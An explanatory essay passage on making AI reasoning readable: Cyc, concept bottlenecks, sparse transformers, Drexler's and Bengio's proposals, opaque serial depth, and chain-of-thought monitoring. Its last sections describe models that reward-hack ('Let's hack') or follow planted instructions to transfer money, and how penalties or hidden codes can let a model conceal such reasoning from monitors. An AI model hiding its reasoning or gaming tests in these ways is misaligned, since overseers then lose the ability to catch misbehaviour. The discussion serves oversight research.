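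Readers of such an argument can dispute a particular step. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc detected possible insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. An investigator who sees this inference can judge how strong it is and check whether the two ever spoke.

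The whole argument is harder to judge, because nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. For example, some people don't love their children. Lenat and Marcus warn that logic can lead to errors when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. If each of a hundred steps holds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold only about 13% of the time. A reader who finds every step reasonable may therefore accept a conclusion that has little support. Cyc reduces this danger by also collecting any arguments it can find against a conclusion.

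Critics attacked the project mainly for its cost and its results. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it produced about 30 million assertions and cost about $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn for itself by reading, but it never did. The rate of progress is consistent with Liu's verdict. The abstract of Lenat's 1995 article *CYC* reports that the first hundred person-years produced about a million hand-written axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. The later totals work out at 15,000 per person-year. The comparison is rough, because one general rule can replace many specific ones, but a system that had begun to teach itself should have improved on the early rate by far more than half.

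Few outsiders could examine Cyc, so much of the evidence for its abilities comes from Lenat and his company. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was closed. Stephen Wolfram never managed to use it. In *Logic, Math and AI*, he calls it a magnificent experiment that showed, if nothing else, how important it is to build frameworks beyond logic alone. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus concedes that nobody will use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but thinks that somebody still has to achieve what Lenat attempted.

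To run fast enough, Cyc also had to rely on more than 1,100 specialised programs instead of its general theorem prover. The prover could in principle work through any question in Cyc's logical language, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row ran out of time, and the team quietly switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. When Cyc was too slow at some task, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps, and often turned the answer into another program. Clancey had similarly found that doctors' expertise consisted largely of shortcuts.

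Cyc was readable but never highly capable, so it doesn't refute the objection to tool AI. Its failure doesn't prove the objection either, because much of the expense came from writing everything by hand, and later researchers have tried to get readable parts from systems that learn.

### Rules, probabilities and learned numbers

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published in 2013 by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), compares several families of AI methods. It begins with the common view that logic-based systems are usually easier to understand than statistical ones but less useful. A logical statement has one precise meaning and people can inspect it by itself, whereas they can't learn much from a single parameter of a neural network.

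Bayesian networks lie between these extremes. Each node in a network represents a variable, such as whether there has been a burglary, an earthquake or an alarm. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each node gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Users can ask how likely a burglary is, given that the alarm went off during an earthquake. MIRI thought that being able to ask such questions might make a large Bayesian network easier to understand than an equally large set of rules. A participant in the online discussion objected that one of the nodes has to mean exactly what the questioner has in mind. Another correctly replied that a network can handle many questions that don't correspond to any single node, but users still have to build those questions from nodes they understand.

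The spam filters that commenters argued about in 2012 show how readability can disappear gradually. The simplest kind counts words. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "winner" appears in 3% of spam and 0.1% of ordinary mail. The word then multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 30. If "meeting" appears in 0.2% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail, it divides the odds by 10. Ignoring all other words, a message that contains both has 3 to 1 odds of being spam, or a 75% chance.

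These parameters are easier to read than the filter's defender claimed, since each is a ratio of two frequencies. But the filter contains nothing about why "meeting" suggests a message is legitimate, so its owner can't learn from it that spammers will start using the word. In a real message, hundreds of words may each shift the odds a little, and then no short list of words explains the classification.

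A support vector machine can draw its boundary in a space with far more dimensions than there are words, so its parameters no longer correspond to particular words. The commenter who brought up this method expected it to add a few percentage points to a standard measure of how well filters separate spam from other mail. That improvement might justify giving up readable parameters for sorting mail, but it might not for checking a plan to distribute a vaccine.

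MIRI then questioned the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but nobody knew whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. Hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be as hard to understand as a large neural network. MIRI also asked how much people's understanding of a system depends on the software they use to inspect it. MYCIN's rules would have been much harder to use without the WHY and HOW commands, even though they would have contained the same knowledge.

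Another of MIRI's examples, genetic programming, shows that a program in a readable format can still be hard to understand. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to programs, keeps those that work best, and repeats the process many times. The resulting programs are in an ordinary programming language, but they are often long and full of irrelevant parts. Finding the part that produces the result takes a great deal of effort and is sometimes almost impossible. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, were readable partly because people had written them for other people.

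### A million readable steps

Suppose a system avoids all these problems. It gives its chain of inference in plain English, uses only familiar terms, and provides a reason for every rule. If the chain has a million steps and an operator spends ten seconds on each, he needs about 2,800 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

He will also make mistakes. If he judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time, his chance of judging 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over a million steps he can expect about 1,000 errors.

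The reader can find a flaw without judging every step correctly. If one step is wrong, he has a 99.9% chance of noticing when he gets to it. Almost all his errors will be sound steps that he wrongly rejects. If he rechecks each of these in ten minutes, he can correct them all in about 170 hours. A hundred colleagues could share the first reading and finish it in 28 hours each. That would be a reasonable amount of work for a decision that affects a whole country.

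However, the calculation assumes that a flawed step is as easy to judge as any other. A serious flaw is more likely to survive in a step that looks right, and a second reader with the same education may be fooled in the same way. When the work is divided, "safe" might mean one thing in step 12 and another in step 800,000, and each reader may approve their own part without noticing the difference. And if the system never considered the farmers downstream of a reservoir, there is no step about them to reject.

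One way to shorten a long argument is to use a lemma, a result that is proved once and then reused. If an argument needs the same 50-step passage 1,000 times, writing it out each time takes 50,000 steps. Proving it once and citing it 1,000 times takes 1,050, which cuts the reading time from 139 hours to about three, at ten seconds a step. This hides nothing important in mathematics, provided that the lemma's conditions hold wherever it is used, but in everyday reasoning a lemma can hide exceptions. "People love their daughters" follows from two of Cyc's rules, but the sentence doesn't show that it is false for some families, and an argument that uses it 1,000 times may go wrong in many places for the same reason.

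A module is a part of a system that does a defined job, so people can check each module separately and then check how they fit together. Cyc's theorem prover might have needed dozens of links from one place to a larger one to establish that Austin is in the Milky Way. A special module stores all such results in advance and looks up the answer in one step, which saves readers time but requires them to trust the module.

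A module's description can also leave out rare behaviour. Quicksort, a common sorting method, typically needs about two million comparisons to sort 100,000 items, but a simple version needs about five billion if the items start in one of a few unlucky orders. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that 1,000 tests on random lists would probably miss these orders, while an attacker who read the code could construct such a list and use it against the system.

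With enough lemmas and modules, an author can arrange a long argument in layers. Suppose the main argument has 100 steps, each step rests on another argument of 100 steps, and each of those rests on 100 more. An operator can read the main argument in 17 minutes and can follow any one point through all three layers in 50. This is roughly how people read technical reports, and it works well when they know which points to doubt.

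An operator who doesn't know where to look can only check a sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps at the bottom are flawed, a random sample of 300 will include at least one flawed step 95% of the time. If only one step in the million is flawed, the sample will include it 0.03% of the time. Spot-checks can therefore expose careless reasoning but will almost always miss a single fatal mistake, which supports Armstrong's low opinion of them.

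Summaries save even more reading, but somebody has to choose what they leave out. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that fitted its explanations to the user, using ratings of the complexity and importance of the parts of its medical knowledge. This is reasonable when experts already understand the material and can say which parts matter. A system that reaches conclusions new to everyone would have to supply the ratings itself, which brings back Armstrong's problem with summaries.

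## Can learned systems be built to reason in a readable form?

People wrote the rules of MYCIN and the assertions of Cyc by hand, so both were readable, but neither became highly capable. Networks that learn from data have become far more capable, but ordinary training does not require them to use concepts that people know. Some researchers have tried to change this by restricting how a network can learn. Others propose to leave the network unchanged and surround it with parts that people can read.

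### Predictions from named concepts

An ordinary neural network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays takes in the image and gives a grade, with nothing readable in between. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues divided the job in two. The first part of their network scored each X-ray on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part predicted the grade from those scores alone. The scores are called a bottleneck because the second part gets no other information about the image.

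If the second part is a weighted sum, its explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose bone spurs score 3 and have a weight of 0.5, narrowing scores 1 and has a weight of 0.8, and the other scores are zero. The grade is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.3. A doctor who sees no bone spurs on the X-ray can set that score to zero, which lowers the grade to 0.8. Koh and colleagues also built a version that identified birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and reported competitive accuracy on both tasks.

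The arithmetic explains only the second half of the process. The first half is still an ordinary network, and nobody can read how it recognised a bone spur. This matters less with X-rays, because the doctor can check the picture. An operator who sees that a tax reform scored 0.9 on "fair to small businesses" has nothing similar to check the score against.

Somebody also has to choose the concepts and label the training examples. This takes so much expert work that it has limited the use of concept bottlenecks, according to *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026). Researchers increasingly have language models supply the labels, which reduces the expert work but adds the language models' mistakes.

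### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept score can contain more information than the concept it represents. Suppose the first part of a network can give a yes-or-no concept any score from 0 to 1, to three decimal places. The score then has 1,001 possible values and can carry almost ten bits of information, although the concept needs only one. Because training rewards accurate predictions, the two parts of the network may learn to use the spare digits as a private code, which researchers call leakage.

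*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict the label "male". Anyone reading the explanation would think that youth had mattered. Even accurate concept scores can leak extra information in this way. Leakage doesn't make the predictions worse, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal it. One way to detect it is to give the part of the model that predicts the label only the scores for concepts unrelated to the task. If it still predicts well, the scores must contain other information.

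An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Rounding also limits what the network can distinguish, since ten yes-or-no concepts allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Accuracy suffers if the right answer depends on anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of concepts limits how far any such design can escape the trade-off between accuracy and readability.

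Some designs avoid the loss of accuracy by giving the second part information about the input beyond the concepts. The explanation in terms of concepts is then incomplete and may leave out what mattered most. However, removing the extra information can make predictions substantially worse, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

Even a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs, with one training run each, and measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. The original design scored 0.052 and one of its successors 0.108. Another scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

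### Concepts inside a language model

A language model needs far more than ten concepts, and the first attempts were small. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier system that had GPT-4 label the concepts in every text, which took so much work that the system was tested on only 250 samples from each set of texts. The 2024 models can handle large collections and also generate text. Their developers claim that they classify texts as accurately as ordinary models do. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that many such models have only one concept stage, near the output. Its method puts concept stages at several layers, which exposes more of the computation, but the network learns these concepts itself, so people have to work out what they mean.

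A much larger test came in August 2026, when *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presented Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. An automatic process first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. Another model then marked which concepts occur in each passage of over a trillion tokens of training text. In a small blind test, people rated the automatically chosen concept names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

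Just before a language model chooses a token, a list of numbers, h, summarises its computation so far. Steerling-8B divides this list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions of the named concepts, u comes from a much larger number of concepts that the model learned on its own and nobody has named, and ε is the remainder. The last layer calculates a score for every possible token by multiplying and adding, so each score can be split into the same three parts. For instance, a score of 10 for the token "refrigerated" might consist of 5 from named concepts such as vaccine storage, 3 from unnamed concepts and 2 from the remainder.

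Madsen and colleagues correctly describe this division as exact, but it would be exact even if the concepts were chosen at random, because the remainder ε is defined as h − k − u. It matters more how large the remainder is and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Training sometimes deletes the remainder, which discourages the model from relying on it. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read.

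Users can strengthen or weaken a named concept while the model is running, and the text it writes changes accordingly. But most of the concepts are topics or styles, such as Mediterranean cuisine or a formal tone. An operator who knows that "vaccine storage" and "logistics" contributed to a sentence in a plan can tell what the sentence is about, but not whether it follows from the previous one. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The design makes the last step before each token easier to read, but it doesn't shorten a long argument.

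Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the concept stage affects performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with it performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The concept stage makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion.

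This is the best evidence so far that some readability can be achieved with little sacrifice, though this depends on whether larger models could use the same list of concepts. A system that reasoned about things no current model can handle might need a longer list. Steerling-8B was also slightly less readable than the trend in the smaller models had predicted. Concepts were expected to account for 91.5% of the contributions, but the actual share was nearly four percentage points lower.

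### Networks with few connections

Concept bottlenecks leave the main body of a network as tangled as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify it. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, normally connects each of its units to thousands of others. Each connection has a weight, one of the network's parameters. During training, Gao and colleagues repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero and gradually reduced how many could stay nonzero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each unit then has only a few dozen connections.

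The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can follow every step. One unit detects that there was a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

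The circuit for closing lists was more revealing. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model must write either one closing bracket or two. It chooses by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that this crude method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among a hundred tokens they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tried longer lists, it did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a previously unknown failure is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible explanation alone would be.

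Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They found that enlarging a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes this as still difficult.

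Deleting weights from a finished network would take much less computation than training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined this in image classifiers and found that deleting weights didn't simplify their computations. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the networks as a whole had fewer.

The small circuits may also not show what the sparse models do. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple English sentences and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the original model to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. By choosing which nodes to freeze, the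 search had in effect built a new mechanism out of the model's parts.

In another test, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two were of opposite sexes. Many of the circuits he found looked at the second person and chose the opposite pronoun, so they failed completely when both people were of the same sex. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have used a different method. Drori attributes these failures to the search for circuits, not to sparse training, and his results don't undermine explanations that have passed a test like the one with long lists. But they show that a circuit can be small and easy to read without being a reliable explanation.

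Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. By their strictest standard, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity brought a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

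Sparse training improves the form of a computation but can make its description very long. Even if later methods could explain every weight in ten words, explaining a model with ten million nonzero weights would take 100 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 6,700 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights combine. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, and think people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

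### A shared language and separate services

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in his 2021 report *QNRs* that AI systems keep their knowledge in a new kind of language. He called its expressions quasilinguistic neural representations. They replace words with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network has learned to represent meanings, and grammar with a graph, which is a set of points joined by labelled links. A statement that a vaccine must stay cold might link an embedding for the vaccine to one for "cold". The second embedding could also include the exact temperature range and how long the vaccine can stay outside it.

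In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued that such a medium would express more than natural language and be easier for computers to work with. Systems would use it to store and share knowledge, like a library. He hoped these systems could complement or replace today's opaque models and be both more capable and more interpretable. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he explained that he would still use opaque networks for skills such as fluent conversation.

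A person could see which ideas a statement connects and ask for the words nearest to each embedding. But if embeddings can express more than words can, any translation into words must leave something out. Readers of Drexler's graphs would then be in a similar position to McDermott's readers, who saw "is a" and thought they knew what the program would do with it. One commenter on Drexler's post noted that he hadn't discussed drift. An embedding's meaning might gradually change as a system keeps learning, while the graph around it stays the same. Nobody has yet tested the idea at a scale that would show how serious these problems are. Drexler's proposal also addresses the form in which a system stores its knowledge, so it wouldn't make a long argument shorter.

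Drexler's earlier proposal addresses the length of inference chains. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described general AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources, instead of a single agent. For a vaccination campaign, one service might forecast demand, another plan the routes, and a third look for flaws in the plan. Each would deliver a product that people can inspect, such as a table or a map.

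Splitting a task among specialised AI services divides a chain of inference that nobody could follow into sections with readable results between them, though each section may be as opaque as before. This works well if the results are easy to check and the parts fit together. But in planning vaccine deliveries, if the forecast counts patients, the route planner treats that number as doses, and everyone needs two doses, both results could look reasonable and half the vaccine would be missing. Some problems may also be hard to divide because solving them depends on combining ideas from several fields at once. Drexler expected specialised services to outcompete a single unified agent. If he is right, economic pressure would favour the arrangement that is easier to inspect, but developers could also build services that exchange their results in a form people can't read.

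### Explicit hypotheses

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a design close to tool AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use these theories to calculate how probable each answer is.

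Suppose operators ask whether a tax reform will reduce evasion, and the system bases its answer on two theories. It assigns a 60% probability to the theory that people evade tax mainly because the rules are complicated, in which case the reform has an 80% chance of working. It assigns a 40% probability to the theory that they evade it mainly because they expect not to be caught, in which case the reform has a 30% chance. The overall probability that the reform will work is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. The operators can see that this result depends largely on the first theory and ask why the system gives that theory a higher probability. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to "dive into its answers recursively" in this way.

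If the system worked as intended, it would help with both form and length, since operators could start with a short answer and examine only the parts they doubted. But a realistic question involves far more theories than anyone could list, so a neural network would have to estimate the total without working through them all, and the theories it displayed might not account for its estimate. Operators could look for inconsistencies by asking about the parts separately, but consistent answers would not prove that the theories had produced the estimate.

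In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. A separate project, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), tested a related idea on existing language models. Its agents had to record their hypotheses, their tests and how strongly they believed each hypothesis. Agents that only had to plan their work always went from a hypothesis to a test, but never wrote down a belief and revised it in light of the evidence. The researchers had to require this kind of readable reasoning because it did not appear by itself.

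With the requirement, the agents' final beliefs clearly separated the hypotheses they had confirmed from those they had rejected. But the record didn't show whether the agents had been right about the hypotheses they trusted most at the start, or hadn't tested them severely enough to overturn them. The agents also reported these beliefs themselves, and their reports may differ from what determined their next step.

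### Models with guarantees

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) allows the system that produces a plan to be unreadable. Its guarantee, like the reservoir's, relies on a world model and a specification of what must not happen. A third component, the verifier, uses both to produce a numerical guarantee. The world model doesn't have to describe the whole world, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

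More cautious assumptions have drawbacks. In the reservoir example, a storm of 25 units broke the assumed limit of 8 a day. Suppose a more cautious model allows for one such storm in any ten days. To be certain that the water stays below 100 units, the operators now have to open the gates on any day that starts with 75 units or more, instead of 90. The guarantee now holds even in such a storm, but the fields downstream flood more often.

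This approach works even when the planner's reasoning is too long to read, but only if the model and the specification are short enough to read. For a national economy, an AI would probably have to learn the model from data.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an agent that would learn a model to predict its surroundings and, at the same time, build a simplified version of that model out of symbols, which a verifier could analyse. The paper describes a vision rather than a finished system, but it cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model's simplification departed from the original. Such a measurement would help operators decide how much to trust a guarantee. It would not make the model readable, since a program can analyse descriptions far too long for any person to read, as one did with the 200-terabyte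 proof about Pythagorean triples.

### Does readability have to cost performance?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One of her examples was a short list of rules for predicting whether people will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. Rudin argued that such results are to be expected because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

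Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or number of offences. People had found the useful concepts before any learning began, whereas a network that starts from pixels or raw text has to find them itself. The knee X-rays suggest that her conclusion can extend to images when specialists already know what to look for, but they don't show that it holds when nobody knows this in advance.

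Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay from the same year. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built in human knowledge and then lost to general methods that relied on more computation. On this view, learning succeeds partly because it isn't confined to concepts that people can name, so confining it would give up some of the advantage. Steerling-8B fits this view to some extent, since its designers added far more unnamed concepts to its 33,000 named ones.

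So far, the sacrifice required seems to depend mainly on how much of the computation people want to read. Naming concepts just before the output requires little sacrifice, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Making the whole network simple enough to trace takes at least a hundred times as much computing power, and the researchers managed it only for small models and simple tasks. These are early attempts and the figures could fall a lot, but no one has yet shown that a network can be both readable throughout and as capable as the best ordinary ones.

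Guide Labs' matched pairs of models come closest to testing the dispute directly, but they had to predict ordinary text, which people wrote using concepts that already had names. A stronger test would use a task where the best networks outperform human experts, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and compare an ordinary network with one restricted to the experts' concepts. The existing concepts would be enough if the restricted network did equally well, but if it did much worse, the ordinary network must have found something useful that the experts had no name for.

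## How much does a model's written chain of thought reveal?

Concept bottlenecks and sparse training are constraints that make a network more readable. Language models write out some of their reasoning in ordinary words even without such constraints, because writing helps them solve problems. In the early 2020s, researchers found that a model got more answers right if the prompt told it to think step by step before answering. The text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought.

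The 2012 commenter hoped to get a readable inner monologue by imitating the human brain. The closest thing so far has come instead from language models, which turned out to work better when they write down intermediate results.

Developers then built training around the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the kind of text that led to high scores more likely. Models that learn this way to write at length before answering are called reasoning models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in prominent published recipes, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's, the score depends mainly on the final answer. The model gets no reward for making the intermediate steps true or clear.

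### Why hard problems make a model write

A transformer passes its results upwards. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed, both for the current token and for earlier ones, but layer 1 can use layer 40's results only through the written token, which the network takes in as new input. If the top layers infer that a vaccine shipment will be late, and reworking the delivery schedule takes another pass through the whole network, the model has to write something about the delay first.

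A network with 100 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps, one per layer, before it writes a token. A longer prompt allows more computation in parallel, but no more sequential steps. If the network writes 1,000 tokens, each building on the last, it can perform about 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 sequential steps.

A problem that seems to need many steps in sequence can sometimes be solved in far fewer. If 1,024 boxes each contain the number of another box, someone who starts at box 1 and opens one box after another needs 1,024 steps to find out where 1,024 moves lead. A machine that handles all the boxes at once can work out where two moves lead from every box, then four, then eight, and reach the answer in ten rounds. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30.

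*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the limit precise by defining opaque serial depth as the longest run of operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten operations in a row, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. To allow for shortcuts, the definition uses the shallowest arrangement of operations, of reasonable size, that computes the same function.

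For a standard transformer with L layers, which represents each token by D numbers and works on a text of T tokens, this depth grows no faster than

L × (log T + log D).

Each layer adds up numbers across the D positions and across the T tokens, and the pairing method lets it do both sums in few successive steps. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T. For the longest text the model accepts, this limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the limit, but every token the model writes allows another 11,000 or more.

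These figures are upper limits, because the same function might be computed in fewer steps and nobody has a practical way to find the minimum. A larger model can also have a lower figure. An automatic calculation gave a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, 28 layers and a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

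The limit matters for tool AI because planning seems to be one of the tasks that need depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time. One such problem is finding the best course of action when each step has uncertain results. A transformer that did a lot of this kind of planning would probably have to write some of it down.

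The chain of thought still leaves out most of the model's computation. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits of information, but a large network does billions of multiplications to choose it. The depth limit applies only to sequential steps, so the network can evaluate thousands of considerations in parallel and output a single word.

The limit also assumes that people can read what the model writes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a written token as readable if the model learned it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers did not later add new symbols or rebuild the network to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Measured this way, the opaque serial depth of openly available models closely follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, although designs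 that feed internal numbers back to the lower layers could raise it a great deal. The rules consider only how developers built a model, so its text counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this so that developers could calculate the depth before training begins.

### Useful but fragile

In July 2025, about forty researchers, many at competing companies, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers have automatic monitors read their models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They gave two reasons to expect this to work. First, a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, because its depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence without writing, and the most serious harms, such as sabotage that nobody notices, probably require long planning. Second,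 a model often writes out its reasoning on easier tasks too. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack", and others have written that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

Nobody knows how much of this openness exists because models need to write out their reasoning, and how much is only a tendency. Korbak and colleagues thought the tendency could disappear, for instance if training rewarded shorter texts or if a model detected monitoring. Need is a more reliable basis for openness, but it guarantees only that the text contains something the model uses. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expected current models to use words roughly as people do, because the models first learned language by predicting what people write.

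They also listed ways developers could lose the benefit. More reinforcement learning on final answers might let the text drift away from plain English. New designs might let models reason at length without writing. Developers might also train on the text itself, for example by penalising a model whenever it writes "Let's hack". The penalty may teach the model to leave out the words but still hack.

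This last danger limits how developers can use OpenAI's method of rewarding solutions that a small verifier can check. Applied to a chain of thought, the same kind of reward could improve the argument while making it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues did not oppose all such training, since it might also improve the reasoning itself, but they wanted developers to weigh that benefit against the possible harm to the record. A developer who wants a chain of thought to stay informative may have to leave it ungraded, even when it contains mistakes.

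### Legible, faithful or monitorable

Calling a chain of thought transparent can mean that a reader can follow it (legibility), that it reflects the computation behind the answer (faithfulness), or that an observer can use it to detect a specified property of the model's behaviour (monitorability). A chain of thought can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Suppose a model recommends storing a vaccine in warehouse B because of a note in its input that the buyer prefers B. If it writes two clear paragraphs about road access and never mentions the note, the text is legible but not faithful. If it writes "note wants B, go B" in the middle of a garbled page, few people could follow the page, but a monitor checking for the note's influence would find it. If the model reasons wrongly about refrigeration and writes that reasoning down accurately, the text is faithful, but a monitor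 that knows little about refrigeration will miss the mistake.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways for a text to be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer early and then write reasons for it. Researchers can test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.
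- The model may need to write in order to have more steps for its computation, while the words don't express what it computes. Cutting or altering the text shows whether the answer depends on it.
- The words may contain a hidden code. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should then lower the model's accuracy.

Monitorability is easier to test, because researchers only need to know the truth about the property being monitored. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds of test that OpenAI researchers developed. Depending on the test, a monitor reads the chain of thought and has to tell whether somebody altered the prompt, which method led to a correct answer, or whether the answer has a certain property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead uses a language model to rate the chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning how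 much of the necessary reasoning it contains. This takes little enough compute to do often, but a well-written false account could score highly on both.

### Tests with planted hints

In 2025 Anthropic published a test of chain-of-thought faithfulness. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer, to two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another put the answer in what looked like data attached to the question. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

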